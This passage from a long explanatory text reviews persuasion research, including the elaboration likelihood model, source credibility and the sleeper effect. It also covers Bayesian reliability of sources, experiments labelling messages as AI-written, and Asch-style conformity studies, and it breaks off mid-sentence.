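The objection matters more to anyone who wants practical advice. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that work on attentive audiences, telling a speechwriter to use strong arguments on an attentive audience doesn't help her decide what to write. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, therefore called for an account of argument quality that does not depend on persuasive effects. One candidate sorts arguments by type and provides critical questions for evaluating each. For example, an argument from explanation might be that there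 is probably arsenic in the well because the children have a skin complaint that arsenic would explain. One critical question for this type is whether there are reasons to doubt the thing being explained, in this case that the children have the complaint.

The pretested arguments may also differ in more than strength. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, earlier experiments mixed the strength of an argument with its valence, roughly how good or bad the things it mentions are. In Fishbein and Ajzen's sum, valence belongs with e, the value of an attribute, while strength has more to do with b, how firmly people believe that the object has it. Higher test scores across a university, for example, are both a bigger benefit than one friend's job and a better-documented one. The students due to take the exam next year may simply have cared more about the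 benefits it would bring them. Comparing a message that offers weak proof of a large benefit with one that offers strong proof of a small benefit would help to separate strength from valence.

A pretest also doesn't establish an argument's quality for every audience. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes research showing that people's background beliefs affect how they rate an argument's quality. This may not matter much for arguments about an exam requirement, but an argument about abortion or immigration that looks strong in a pretest on one campus may provoke mostly objections on another.

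### Two kinds of processing, or one

Petty and Cacioppo built these findings into the elaboration likelihood model, which they set out in full in 1986. Elaboration is how much a receiver thinks about the merits of a message, and it varies continuously from almost none to a great deal. People elaborate when they are both motivated and able to. Personal relevance mostly affects motivation, while distraction, lack of time and lack of background knowledge affect ability. When elaboration is high, people's attitudes come mainly from their thoughts about the merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When it is low, attitudes depend more on cues such as an impressive title or a likeable face, which they call the peripheral route. The same fact about a source can affect attitudes in different ways at different levels of elaboration.

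The model also predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought will last longer, resist later attacks better and guide behaviour more closely. If so, a message that persuaded people because they thought about it may have quite a different effect a month later from one that persuaded them because they liked the speaker, even if both had the same effect at first.

Shelly Chaiken developed a closely related account, the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing people examine the arguments, and in heuristic processing they apply simple rules such as "experts are usually right" or "more arguments make a better case". In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), highly involved people changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, whether or not they liked the source. Less involved people changed more when the source was likeable, and the number of arguments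 made no difference to them. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since a reader can notice that there are six without thinking about any of them. So in their own experiment they always used eight arguments and varied the quality.

The heuristic-systematic model also describes when people stop thinking. They use the least effort that will give them the confidence they want in their judgement. When a colleague asks her in passing about the water, Dana may rely on the laboratory's reputation. Before mixing formula for a newborn, she will want to be surer, so she reads the report. Its arguments then add to the impression the laboratory's reputation has already made, or may override it. The reputation can also affect how she reads an ambiguous passage.

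Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) praised both models but denied that persuasion needs two kinds of process. In their single-process account, arguments and cues are both evidence, and people use if-then rules to draw conclusions from them. A student might reason that if exams raised scores elsewhere, they will raise them here, or that if the Carnegie Commission recommends an exam, it is probably a good idea. Wyer's conditional equation fits either inference, with A as the evidence from elsewhere or the recommendation.

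On this view, the classic experiments confused the type of evidence with how hard it was to use. Students learned about the source in a line or two before the recording, while the arguments came later and took several minutes to follow, so those with little motivation relied on the easier information about the source. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and complicated, the source's expertise mattered more to people for whom the issue was relevant.

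This counts against any simple rule that people ignore sources when an issue affects them personally. It counts less clearly against the elaboration likelihood model, whose defenders can reply that a careful reader may treat expertise as an argument. The accounts differ more clearly at the low end of the scale, where Petty and Cacioppo include processes that seem to involve no reasoning, such as coming to like something merely because one has seen it often. Someone who believes in a single process must either find an inference behind that liking or say that it is not persuasion. The dispute matters less for many practical purposes, because both sides expect people with little motivation or time to use whatever evidence is easiest to use.

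### Confidence in one's own thoughts

People can also doubt their own thoughts. Dana may suspect that the water company paid for the test, but distrust that thought because she knows she is suspicious of everybody. Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed in 2002 that thoughts affect attitudes more when people are confident in them, which is known as self-validation. One could include this in the thought-listing index by weighting each thought by the person's confidence in it. If Dana is only half confident in each of her four favourable thoughts but fully confident in her one objection, the index drops from 0.6 to (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.33, although she has listed the same thoughts.

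Briñol and Petty tested the idea by asking people to nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to try out headphones. When the arguments were strong, people who nodded agreed more than people who shook their heads. When the arguments were weak, they agreed less, which suggests that nodding gave them more confidence in their objections. If nodding only put people in an agreeable mood, it should have made the weak arguments more persuasive too. The effect should appear only at the high end of the elaboration scale, where people think enough about a message to have thoughts they can trust or doubt.

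Making an audience feel confident helps a persuader only if the audience's thoughts already favor the message.

### Do the results hold up?

The most direct challenge to this research came from Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at about twenty sites repeated ten psychological experiments. One was a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the original, people with a high need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than people with a low need for cognition did. This difference is central to the elaboration likelihood model, since people who like thinking should do more of it.

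Many Labs 3 did not reproduce the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records that the 2,365 participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but the interaction was not reliably different from zero. In the original experiment, it accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation left after the other effects in the analysis.

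Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication differed from the original study in important ways. For instance, to save time, the replicators had measured need for cognition with six questions, while the original scale had 34. Researchers can raise this kind of objection after any failed replication, but Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested it. They ran both the Many Labs procedure and a revised one, and found the interaction only with the revised one.

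Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They found the interaction using the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell's team had reported, accounting for about 2.4 per cent of the remaining variation. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (p = 0.135), though this does not show that the two are equally good. They still recommended using the revised procedure, with large samples.

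So the interaction probably exists, at roughly a seventh of its original size. Studies with a few dozen people can easily miss an effect that small, and those that detect it will tend to exaggerate it. The dispute was about a personality trait, and the effect of personal relevance was not retested. The evidence for that effect is also uneven. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that earlier studies of whether personal stakes make people process messages without bias gave "somewhat unstable results". Its two experiments found some support for the idea when people knew little about the topic.

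Pooled results are more favorable to the model. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly supports the model's predictions about argument quality. Pooling reduces the noise of small samples, but we still can't tell what made the arguments strong if the original researchers chose them by their effects.

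People who cannot or will not think about a message may rely more on its source's credibility, but this depends partly on whether they already have an attitude. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) compared experiments on people who had a prior attitude with experiments on people who did not. Credibility had an extra effect on people with little ability or motivation to think about the message only when they had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message. For example, a tired commuter with no opinion about a newly discovered pollutant may take a laboratory's word for it, but Dana, who has doubted her tap water for years, will not necessarily give the laboratory's name more weight just because she is too tired to read the report.

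## Source credibility

If Dana judges the report by its source, she has to assess the source's expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how much a source knows about the subject, and trustworthiness is how likely the source is to pass that knowledge on honestly. Together they make up source credibility, which depends on the receiver, so neighbors can disagree completely about how credible the same newspaper is.

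People usually judge expertise by signs such as a degree, a job title or a record of being right, because checking it directly would take much of the knowledge they lack. They also judge it by the quality of the arguments. Students in the exam experiment rated the source's qualifications higher after hearing strong arguments. Trustworthiness depends more on motive, so Dana might ask who paid the laboratory and what its owners would lose by reporting bad news. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) gives the example of a message about a political candidate that comes from the rival party. Its writer may know the candidate's record better than anyone and still describe it unfairly. A retired neighbour with nothing to gain may be trustworthy but lack the expertise to test water.

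### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, kept the text of an article the same and changed the source named at the end. Their subjects, students in a history course at Yale, first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and asked them to read four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine.

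Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In the survey, 93.7 per cent of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1.3 per cent for *Pravda*. Each article came in a version for and a version against, and Hovland and Weiss chose sources that could plausibly have written either, so students could not infer the conclusion from the name.

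They measured the net change of opinion, which is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change just after reading | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| Further change over the next four weeks | −10.7 | +7.4 |

Just after the students finished reading, trusted sources had more than three times the effect of distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, and both groups were about 12 to 14 points above where they had started. The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, correctly answering an average of 3.36 out of four factual questions when they trusted the source and 3.26 when they did not. They also forgot the facts at about the same rate.

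The effect of the source varied a lot between topics. The net change on submarines was 36 per cent with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The main results come from only 61 students, because most of the 223 who took part missed at least one session. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of trustworthiness and expertise, because the sources differed in both. For example, the editors of *Pravda* had reasons to mislead Americans about submarines, and they probably also knew less than Oppenheimer about how to build them.

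Every article in Hovland and Weiss's study named a source, so they could not tell whether trusted names had increased persuasion or distrusted names had reduced it. Later studies indicate that distrusted names reduce it. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled experiments that included an unattributed message and found that it persuaded people about as well as the same message from a credible source. They suggest that readers assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise.

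### The sleeper effect

Hovland had seen a delayed rise in agreement before. During the war he and his colleagues showed soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. They called this the sleeper effect.

They proposed that the audience discounts the message at first. The arguments move opinion toward the message, but knowing that they come from a propagandist (later called the discounting cue) limits the change. If the effect of the arguments lasts longer than the effect of the cue, agreement rises.

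The Yale students remembered their sources too well to fit the earliest version of this account, in which people forget who was speaking. Those who had disagreed with a distrusted source had the poorest recall, but even they could name the source 55 per cent of the time after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the source and the content become less closely linked in memory. A student could still say "*Pravda*" if asked who wrote the article, but the name no longer came to mind when he thought about submarines.

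If so, reminding people of the source should bring the discount back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's figures for that experiment, agreement with a distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 SD among people who were reminded of the speaker just before the later test and rose by 0.11 SD among people who were not. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither differs reliably from zero.

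Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, proposed instead that the arguments and the cue act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different speeds. If the arguments are worth +10 points at first and the cue −10, opinion does not change initially. If the effect of the arguments then halves every four weeks and that of the cue every week, after four weeks they are worth +5 and about −0.6, and opinion has risen by 4.4 points. This should happen mainly when people learn about the source after reading the message, because the effect of what they learn first tends to last longer. In the last of their experiments, when the cue came after the message, agreement rose by 0.23 SD for a short message and 0.30 SD for a long one. When the cue came first, agreement fell by 0.08 SD.

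Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Agreement with credible sources fell over time by 0.21 SD, while agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08 SD. The difference is reliable, and researchers call it a *relative* sleeper effect. An *absolute* sleeper effect would require agreement with the discounted message to rise more than opinion rises in control groups, who read nothing. On average it did not, because opinion in the control groups also rose by 0.08 SD. This makes the 7.4-point rise at Yale look less impressive, since that experiment had no control group that could have shown a similar rise.

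The average covers studies with very different results, however, and Kumkale and Albarracín found larger increases under certain conditions. Both the arguments and the discounting cue had to have a strong initial effect. If the arguments are weak, there is no lost persuasion to recover, and if the cue hardly reduces agreement, there is little room for a later rise. The increase was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for doubt after reading it.

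In some experiments from 1978, agreement later rose more in groups where the discounting cue had at first cancelled almost all of the message's effect. It rose by 0.39 to 0.44 SD in three such groups, but by at most 0.23 SD in four others where the message had kept an effect of 0.15 to 0.40 SD despite the cue. Part of this difference may be an artefact. If a group scores low on the first test by chance, the cue will seem to have worked well, and the group will probably score higher next time anyway. The typical study in this literature also had only 27 people in the discounted condition, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

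The relative sleeper effect is real, but the absolute effect appears only under fairly demanding conditions. Albarracín (2017) argues that the traditional account is too narrow and that a credible source with weak arguments can also gain influence over time.

### How much a source's word is worth

Probability theory offers a standard for how much a source should change a person's beliefs. Suppose a source tells Dana that the water is safe. With probability r the source is reliable, meaning that it correctly reports whether the water is safe. Otherwise it is unreliable, and has probability q of saying the water is safe whether or not that is true.

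If the water is safe, Dana will hear this claim from a reliable source, or from an unreliable one that happens to make it, with a total probability of r + (1 − r)q. If the water is unsafe, she will hear it only from an unreliable source, with probability (1 − r)q. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

LR = (r + (1 − r)q) / ((1 − r)q)

Dana updates her belief by multiplying her odds by this ratio. Her prior probability is 0.60, so her prior odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. For a laboratory with r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Her odds become 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a probability of about 0.93.

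| Who tells Dana that the water is safe | r | q | LR | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.93 |
| A stranger on a forum | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| The water company's spokesman | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| A man who sells filters | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.90 |

The salesman is no more reliable than the spokesman, but he has a strong motive to criticize the tap water. Dana learns very little from hearing the spokesman call the water safe, because he would say so whether or not it was. The salesman would rarely say so unless it was true. The effect of a source's motive therefore depends on the claim, and a biased source can provide excellent evidence when it speaks against its own interest.

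If a source must be both competent and honest to be reliable, and the two are independent, then the probability that it is reliable, r, is the product of the probabilities of each. For example, a chemist with a doctorate and a conflict of interest might have a 0.9 chance of being competent but only a 0.3 chance of being honest. Then r is 0.27, so the chemist's expertise does not make up for the conflict of interest.

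The likelihood ratio has a minimum of 1, when r = 0, so distrust of this kind can give Dana a reason to ignore a message but not to move away from it. She would have a reason to move away only if she thought the source was more likely to call the water safe when it was unsafe than when it was safe. In the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, people who read a discounted message still moved slightly towards it on average, as we would expect from the model.

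### When distrust entrenches an error

A message is also evidence about its source. Dana thinks there is a 0.60 chance that the water is safe, and her brother thinks the chance is only 0.10. They both initially give a new laboratory an r of 0.5, with q = 0.5, so its likelihood ratio is 3 for each of them. When the laboratory reports that the water is safe, Dana's belief rises to 0.82 and her brother's to 0.25.

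Their trust in the laboratory, however, moves in opposite directions. If p is a person's prior belief in the claim, the new value of r is

rp / (rp + (1 − r)q)

which is about 0.55 for Dana and 0.17 for her brother. To him the report looked like a mistake, and mistakes come from unreliable laboratories. If the same laboratory next reports on the school's water, its word will multiply Dana's odds by 3.4 and his by only 1.4.

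Neither of them has made an error of logic so far. But if the water is safe, the brother has lost trust in a source for being right, and he will learn less from it in future. Someone who starts with enough wrong beliefs can in this way come to distrust most of the people who could correct him.

He might also make a real error, by using the same disagreement twice. Suppose he first decides that the laboratory must be unreliable because of what it said, lowers r to 0.17, and only then works out how much to believe the report. His belief rises to just 0.13 instead of 0.25. His low opinion of the water has counted once as his prior and again as a reason to dismiss the evidence. (People also discredit sources as a deliberate defence, which belongs with the other ways of resisting persuasion.)

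A good test of whether distrust is rational is whether it rests on anything besides the disputed claim. The laboratory's funding would qualify, and so would an earlier reading that a second laboratory had contradicted. If the brother's only reason to distrust the laboratory is that it disagrees with him, he should count that disagreement only once. He should also not set r at exactly zero, because then no report from that laboratory, on any subject, could change his mind about the water or the laboratory.

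The Yale students' prior opinions affected how they judged an article. When an article carried a trusted name, 71.7 per cent of those who already agreed with its conclusion thought the facts justified it, compared with 50.0 per cent of those who did not. With a distrusted name, the figures were 51.2 and 36.7 per cent. A reader's prior opinion made about as much difference as the name. But Hovland and Weiss found no significant change in how trustworthy the students rated the sources, so a single article that students disagreed with did not do lasting damage to its source's reputation.

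### What a source does to a reader's thinking

The model treats a source as a multiplier but doesn't specify how the source affects the reader's thinking. The simplest possibility is that the reader uses the source's name as a shortcut, as in Chaiken's heuristic processing, and accepts the report without examining it.

The name on a report can also affect how someone interprets it when they do read it. If Dana expects the report to be dishonest, she may take a missing date as a sign of a cover-up rather than the typing error she would have assumed in a report she trusted. She can still follow the arguments and remember them later.

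The name of a source may also change how much a reader thinks about the message. She might stop reading a report from a firm she considers unreliable, or read it more carefully to look for a trick. The effect of closer reading depends on how good the arguments are. If they are strong, a suspicious reader may end up more convinced than a trusting one who skimmed.

Finally, a source can change a reader's confidence in thoughts she has already had. If Dana finds a report convincing and then learns that a respected institute wrote it, she has more reason to trust her favourable reaction. The self-validation account implies that a respected source can also make a weak report less persuasive. If Dana mostly thought of objections while reading, learning that the institute wrote the report could make her more confident in those objections.

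Naming the source after the text helps to tell these possibilities apart, because the name cannot affect how carefully someone has already read. At Yale the names came at the end of each article, and equal scores on the factual questions suggest that all the students had read with similar care. Yet in 14 of 16 comparisons, they judged the same text less fair or less justified when it carried the distrusted name. The source may have biased their thoughts about the text, or they may have had no detailed thoughts about fairness and used the name as a shortcut when asked.

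### A language model as the source

Language models allow a cleaner version of the Yale experiment because researchers can attribute the same text to a machine or a person. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used messages that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

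Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points larger than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Nearly 95 per cent of people shown the AI label and 89 per cent of those shown the human label believed the label, so disbelief does not explain the lack of a detectable effect.

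The experiment rules out a large effect of the AI label but not a small one. Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced the change by up to 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total. Compared with the human label, the reduction could be as large as 2.9 points. Among participants who believed their label, the estimated reduction relative to the human label grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, but they were one of several subgroups the researchers checked.

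*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations in place of single messages. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or other claim that they believed but experts reject, and then had a short exchange with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Half were told that they were talking to an AI and half that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither what participants were told about the speaker nor instructing the model to sound more human made a significant difference.

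This comparison is weaker than it looks, because participants could take an "expert" to be a machine. At the end of the study, only 45 per cent of the "expert" group wrote something that clearly showed they thought their partner was human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. The "expert" group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5 per cent against 42.7). Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded participants who had suspected an AI, or when they assumed that dropouts had not changed their beliefs. The first check is less secure, because people who guess correctly may differ from people who don't.

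### Tests that disagree

Other experiments have found that people give a message less weight when they think it comes from a machine. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were attributed to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI, not because of it. On that view, chatbots lose some influence when people know they are machines, but they still persuade.

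The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar split. In one experiment, participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially a human expert. In another, disclosing AI involvement made the author seem less competent but did not lower people's opinion of the advice or their intention to use it. Much of the apparent conflict may arise because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues' main measure of persuasion was attitude change, not ratings of the message.

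Influence falls most clearly when people are warned about a speaker's motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Participants given the stronger of two warnings rated the model 0.31 SD less persuasive and were 0.20 SD less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10 SD, so the warning seems to have damaged that model's credibility more than the credibility of chatbots in general.

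These results fit together quite well under the Bayesian model. Readers can't learn from the label "AI" how often the source is right or what it would say regardless of the truth, and when the AI was called an "expert", participants may have given it about the same r as a person. Readers can learn something about q from a warning of political bias, because a biased model would make certain claims whether or not they were true.

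### Whether knowing the source protects the receiver

Knowing the source of a message can protect people from being persuaded if it gives them a reason to doubt the message and they use that reason. Attributing messages to *Pravda* had this effect in the Yale experiments, at least for a while. A label that only identifies the author as a machine gives most readers no such reason, and the evidence so far suggests that it offers them little protection, though disclosure laws may serve other purposes.

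Readers can reasonably disregard such a label when an argument contains its own evidence and they can check it, because the author's identity should then make little difference. But participants in the labelling experiment mostly had to take the messages' facts and expert endorsements on trust. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors by hand before anyone read the messages, so participants lost little by treating the machine as they would a policy expert. Trusting uncorrected text as much is riskier, and readers can't judge how much riskier from the label alone.

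Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. A 2010 meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found that credibility matters more when people have no firm prior attitude and little information from which to form one. Most participants met the first condition but not the second, because the messages gave them plenty of information. An AI label might have a larger effect on a short post that makes a claim without supporting it.

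The effect of a label or warning can also wear off. Gallegos and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues both measured beliefs straight after the message or conversation, so neither experiment shows what a label does a month later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* finds that warnings on false news headlines help only briefly. Belief in the headlines rose again within two weeks, even when the warning came before the headline, an order that should make a sleeper effect less likely. If people stop connecting a claim with the reason to doubt it, a reminder just before they vote or buy something might help more than a label they saw weeks earlier. The evidence for reminders is thin, though, and comes largely from Kelman and Hovland's 1953 experiment.

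## Social pressure and apparent consensus

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Nearly all of Dana's neighbours, for example, drink the tap water, though none of them has tested it. She may drink it too because she takes their behaviour as evidence that the water is safe (informational influence), or because refusing a glass at a neighbour's table would look rude (normative influence).

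Kelman's classification, from the same decade, describes the results of social influence. Besides compliance, it includes identification, in which a person adopts a view because it belongs to a relationship or group that matters to her. She sincerely holds the view, but only while that relationship is on her mind. In internalisation, she accepts the view because it fits her values and other beliefs, so it no longer depends on anyone else. The attractive speaker in Kelman's 1958 experiment produced identification. When he could not see their answers, students who had heard him still agreed if they had just been reminded of him, but agreed less if they had not.

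The two schemes overlap only partly. Normative influence often leads to compliance, but a newcomer who badly wants to belong may come to believe what her new friends believe.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked groups of male college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line before the subject answered. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of these trials. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, while others gave in on most trials.

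Subjects in Asch's experiments made about a quarter as many errors when one of his helpers broke with the majority and gave the correct answers. Errors also fell, to about 9 per cent, when the helper chose a line that was even more wrong than the majority's. This dissenter gave no evidence for the correct line, although he did show that people in the room could see things differently. He also spared the subject from being the only one to disagree, which suggests that much of the pressure was normative.

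When Asch interviewed the subjects who had given wrong answers, few said that the lines had looked equal. Some had decided that their own eyesight or seat must be at fault. Others had known that the group was wrong but did not want to stand out. Errors became much rarer when the subject wrote his answers down while everyone else spoke. This suggests that for most people, the majority changed their answers more than their beliefs, although those who blamed their eyesight did change their minds.

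Deutsch and Gerard tested the two influences by varying the conditions. Some subjects sat in separate cubicles and answered by pressing a button, so nobody could tell who had said what. They made fewer errors than subjects who answered face to face, but more than people judging alone. Since anonymity removes most of the reason to please the group, the remaining errors seem to reflect informational influence. Errors rose sharply when the experimenters promised a prize to the groups with the fewest mistakes, which gave members a reason not to let the others down. Errors fell when subjects had written down their own judgement before hearing anyone else's.

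In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 studies of this type from 17 countries. They found that conformity had declined in the American studies since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries with a more collectivist culture. Drawing on the same analysis, Franzen and Mader report an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications. These figures show that the effect is real but smaller than Asch found. However, error rates measure only the answers people gave, so pooling more studies can't show what participants privately thought. Averages also don't show how the errors were distributed among participants. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59 per cent of participants conformed at least once, and they conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

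### Paying for the right answer

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with students at the University of Bern, placing each one among five helpers. They analysed the answers of 202 students. On the six trials where the helpers lied, unpaid students were wrong 33 per cent of the time, with error rates ranging from 10 to 47 per cent across trials. Students who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong 25 per cent of the time.

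A student who believed the group was right had no reason to abandon its answer for a franc, since he would expect that answer to earn the franc. The 8-point drop in errors must therefore have come largely from students who at least suspected the truth. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because some students may have trusted the group and others may have thought a franc too little to be worth the embarrassment.

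A 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader also describe, fits this reading. They asked 90 people to identify suspects in the presence of two helpers who gave wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The prize gives people a reason to say the answer if they can see it for themselves, and to consult the others if they can't. But the sample was small, and other studies of payment have produced conflicting results.

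The Bern students also answered five political questions aloud, after hearing the helpers all say yes or all say no. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the helpers said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is not directly comparable with the 33 per cent result for lines, although Franzen and Mader remark on how close the two figures are. The 33 per cent is a departure from almost perfect accuracy, while the 38 points are the difference between two groups under pressure in opposite directions. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the effect of each pressure separately is unknown. If the two effects were equal, each would have shifted answers by about 19 points.

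The experiment also does not show whether any student's political attitude changed. The researchers could have asked about trade unions again when each student went to a separate room afterwards to fill in a questionnaire, but the questionnaire measured personality and intelligence. The helpers had given no reasons for their answers, and Franzen and Mader point out that the students may rarely have thought about the political questions.

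### What silence hides

When people say what they think others want to hear, their remarks are a poor guide to what they believe. Most members of a group may privately hold one opinion while believing that most of the others hold the opposite, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 26 men in a group of 30 favour some change and 4 oppose it. In a given month, each opponent has an even chance of mentioning his view, but each supporter has only a one in twenty chance of mentioning his, because he thinks he is outnumbered. On average, the group will hear 2 remarks against the change and 1.3 in favour. A supporter who judges opinion by counting remarks will conclude that his side is in the minority, and will have one more reason to keep quiet.

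For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and brought them together in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

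The experimenters told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 23 per cent of the uninformed men and 32 per cent of the informed men. The increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again.

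| Outcome | Not told the true number | Told the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The last two rows are based on the husbands' reports, and the study was too small to establish whether more wives were employed. In a second experiment, which recorded behaviour directly, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing from home and a better-paid version of the job in shopping malls. Some first learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working. Of the women told this, 33 per cent chose the mall job and 26 per cent turned up to do the work, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the others.

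Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether the men in the survey were only being polite to the researchers when they expressed support for women's work. They gave some respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, adding women's work to the list for a random half. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the level of support without exposing anyone's individual view. It was 80 per cent, almost the same as under direct questioning.

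Private opinion about women's work probably changed little here, because most of the men had favoured it from the start. Their beliefs about other men did change, and months later the informed group still thought that more of their neighbours were in favour. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for the men's own opinions a second time, so they cannot rule out that some of the 65 opponents were persuaded. That group was also too small to give a clear answer.

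Supporting women being *allowed* to work is also a fairly undemanding attitude. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimation of others' support, but found markedly different patterns on questions about effects on the family. Correcting people's beliefs about others' views can only help where those beliefs are false, and they may be false on one question but accurate on a closely related one.

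### When the few persuade the many

A minority can influence a majority. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were helpers who called every slide green. The other four said "green" in about 8 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.25 per cent in groups without helpers. When the helpers said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the effect almost vanished. Moscovici concluded that a minority has to be consistent to have influence. He later argued that a minority makes people examine the issue, while a majority makes them compare themselves with others.

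*Believed but Not Said* (2026) gives the usual summary of this literature, which is that majorities mainly produce public agreement, while minorities shift private judgement more than public behaviour. A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues found minority influence mostly on private measures related only indirectly to the issue under discussion. Majorities still had more influence when researchers asked people privately about the issue itself, so the usual summary does not mean that minorities are better at changing minds.

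### Ten voices with one origin

Relying on a group can be sensible. If several people with normal eyesight independently say that line 2 is the longest, a person who sees it differently should wonder about her own eyesight. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on whether they judged independently, as the likelihood ratio in the section on sources shows.

Dana again starts with odds of 1.5 that the water is safe, but now ten strangers on a forum tell her that it is. Like the single stranger earlier, each has a 0.6 probability of saying so if the water is safe and 0.4 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all ten formed their opinions separately, their ratios multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and Dana should be 99 per cent sure. If all ten are repeating one post, they count as one stranger, and the combined ratio is 1.5.

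Usually she cannot tell which it is. Let c be the probability, before she reads what they say, that the ten share an origin. The ratio for ten endorsements is then

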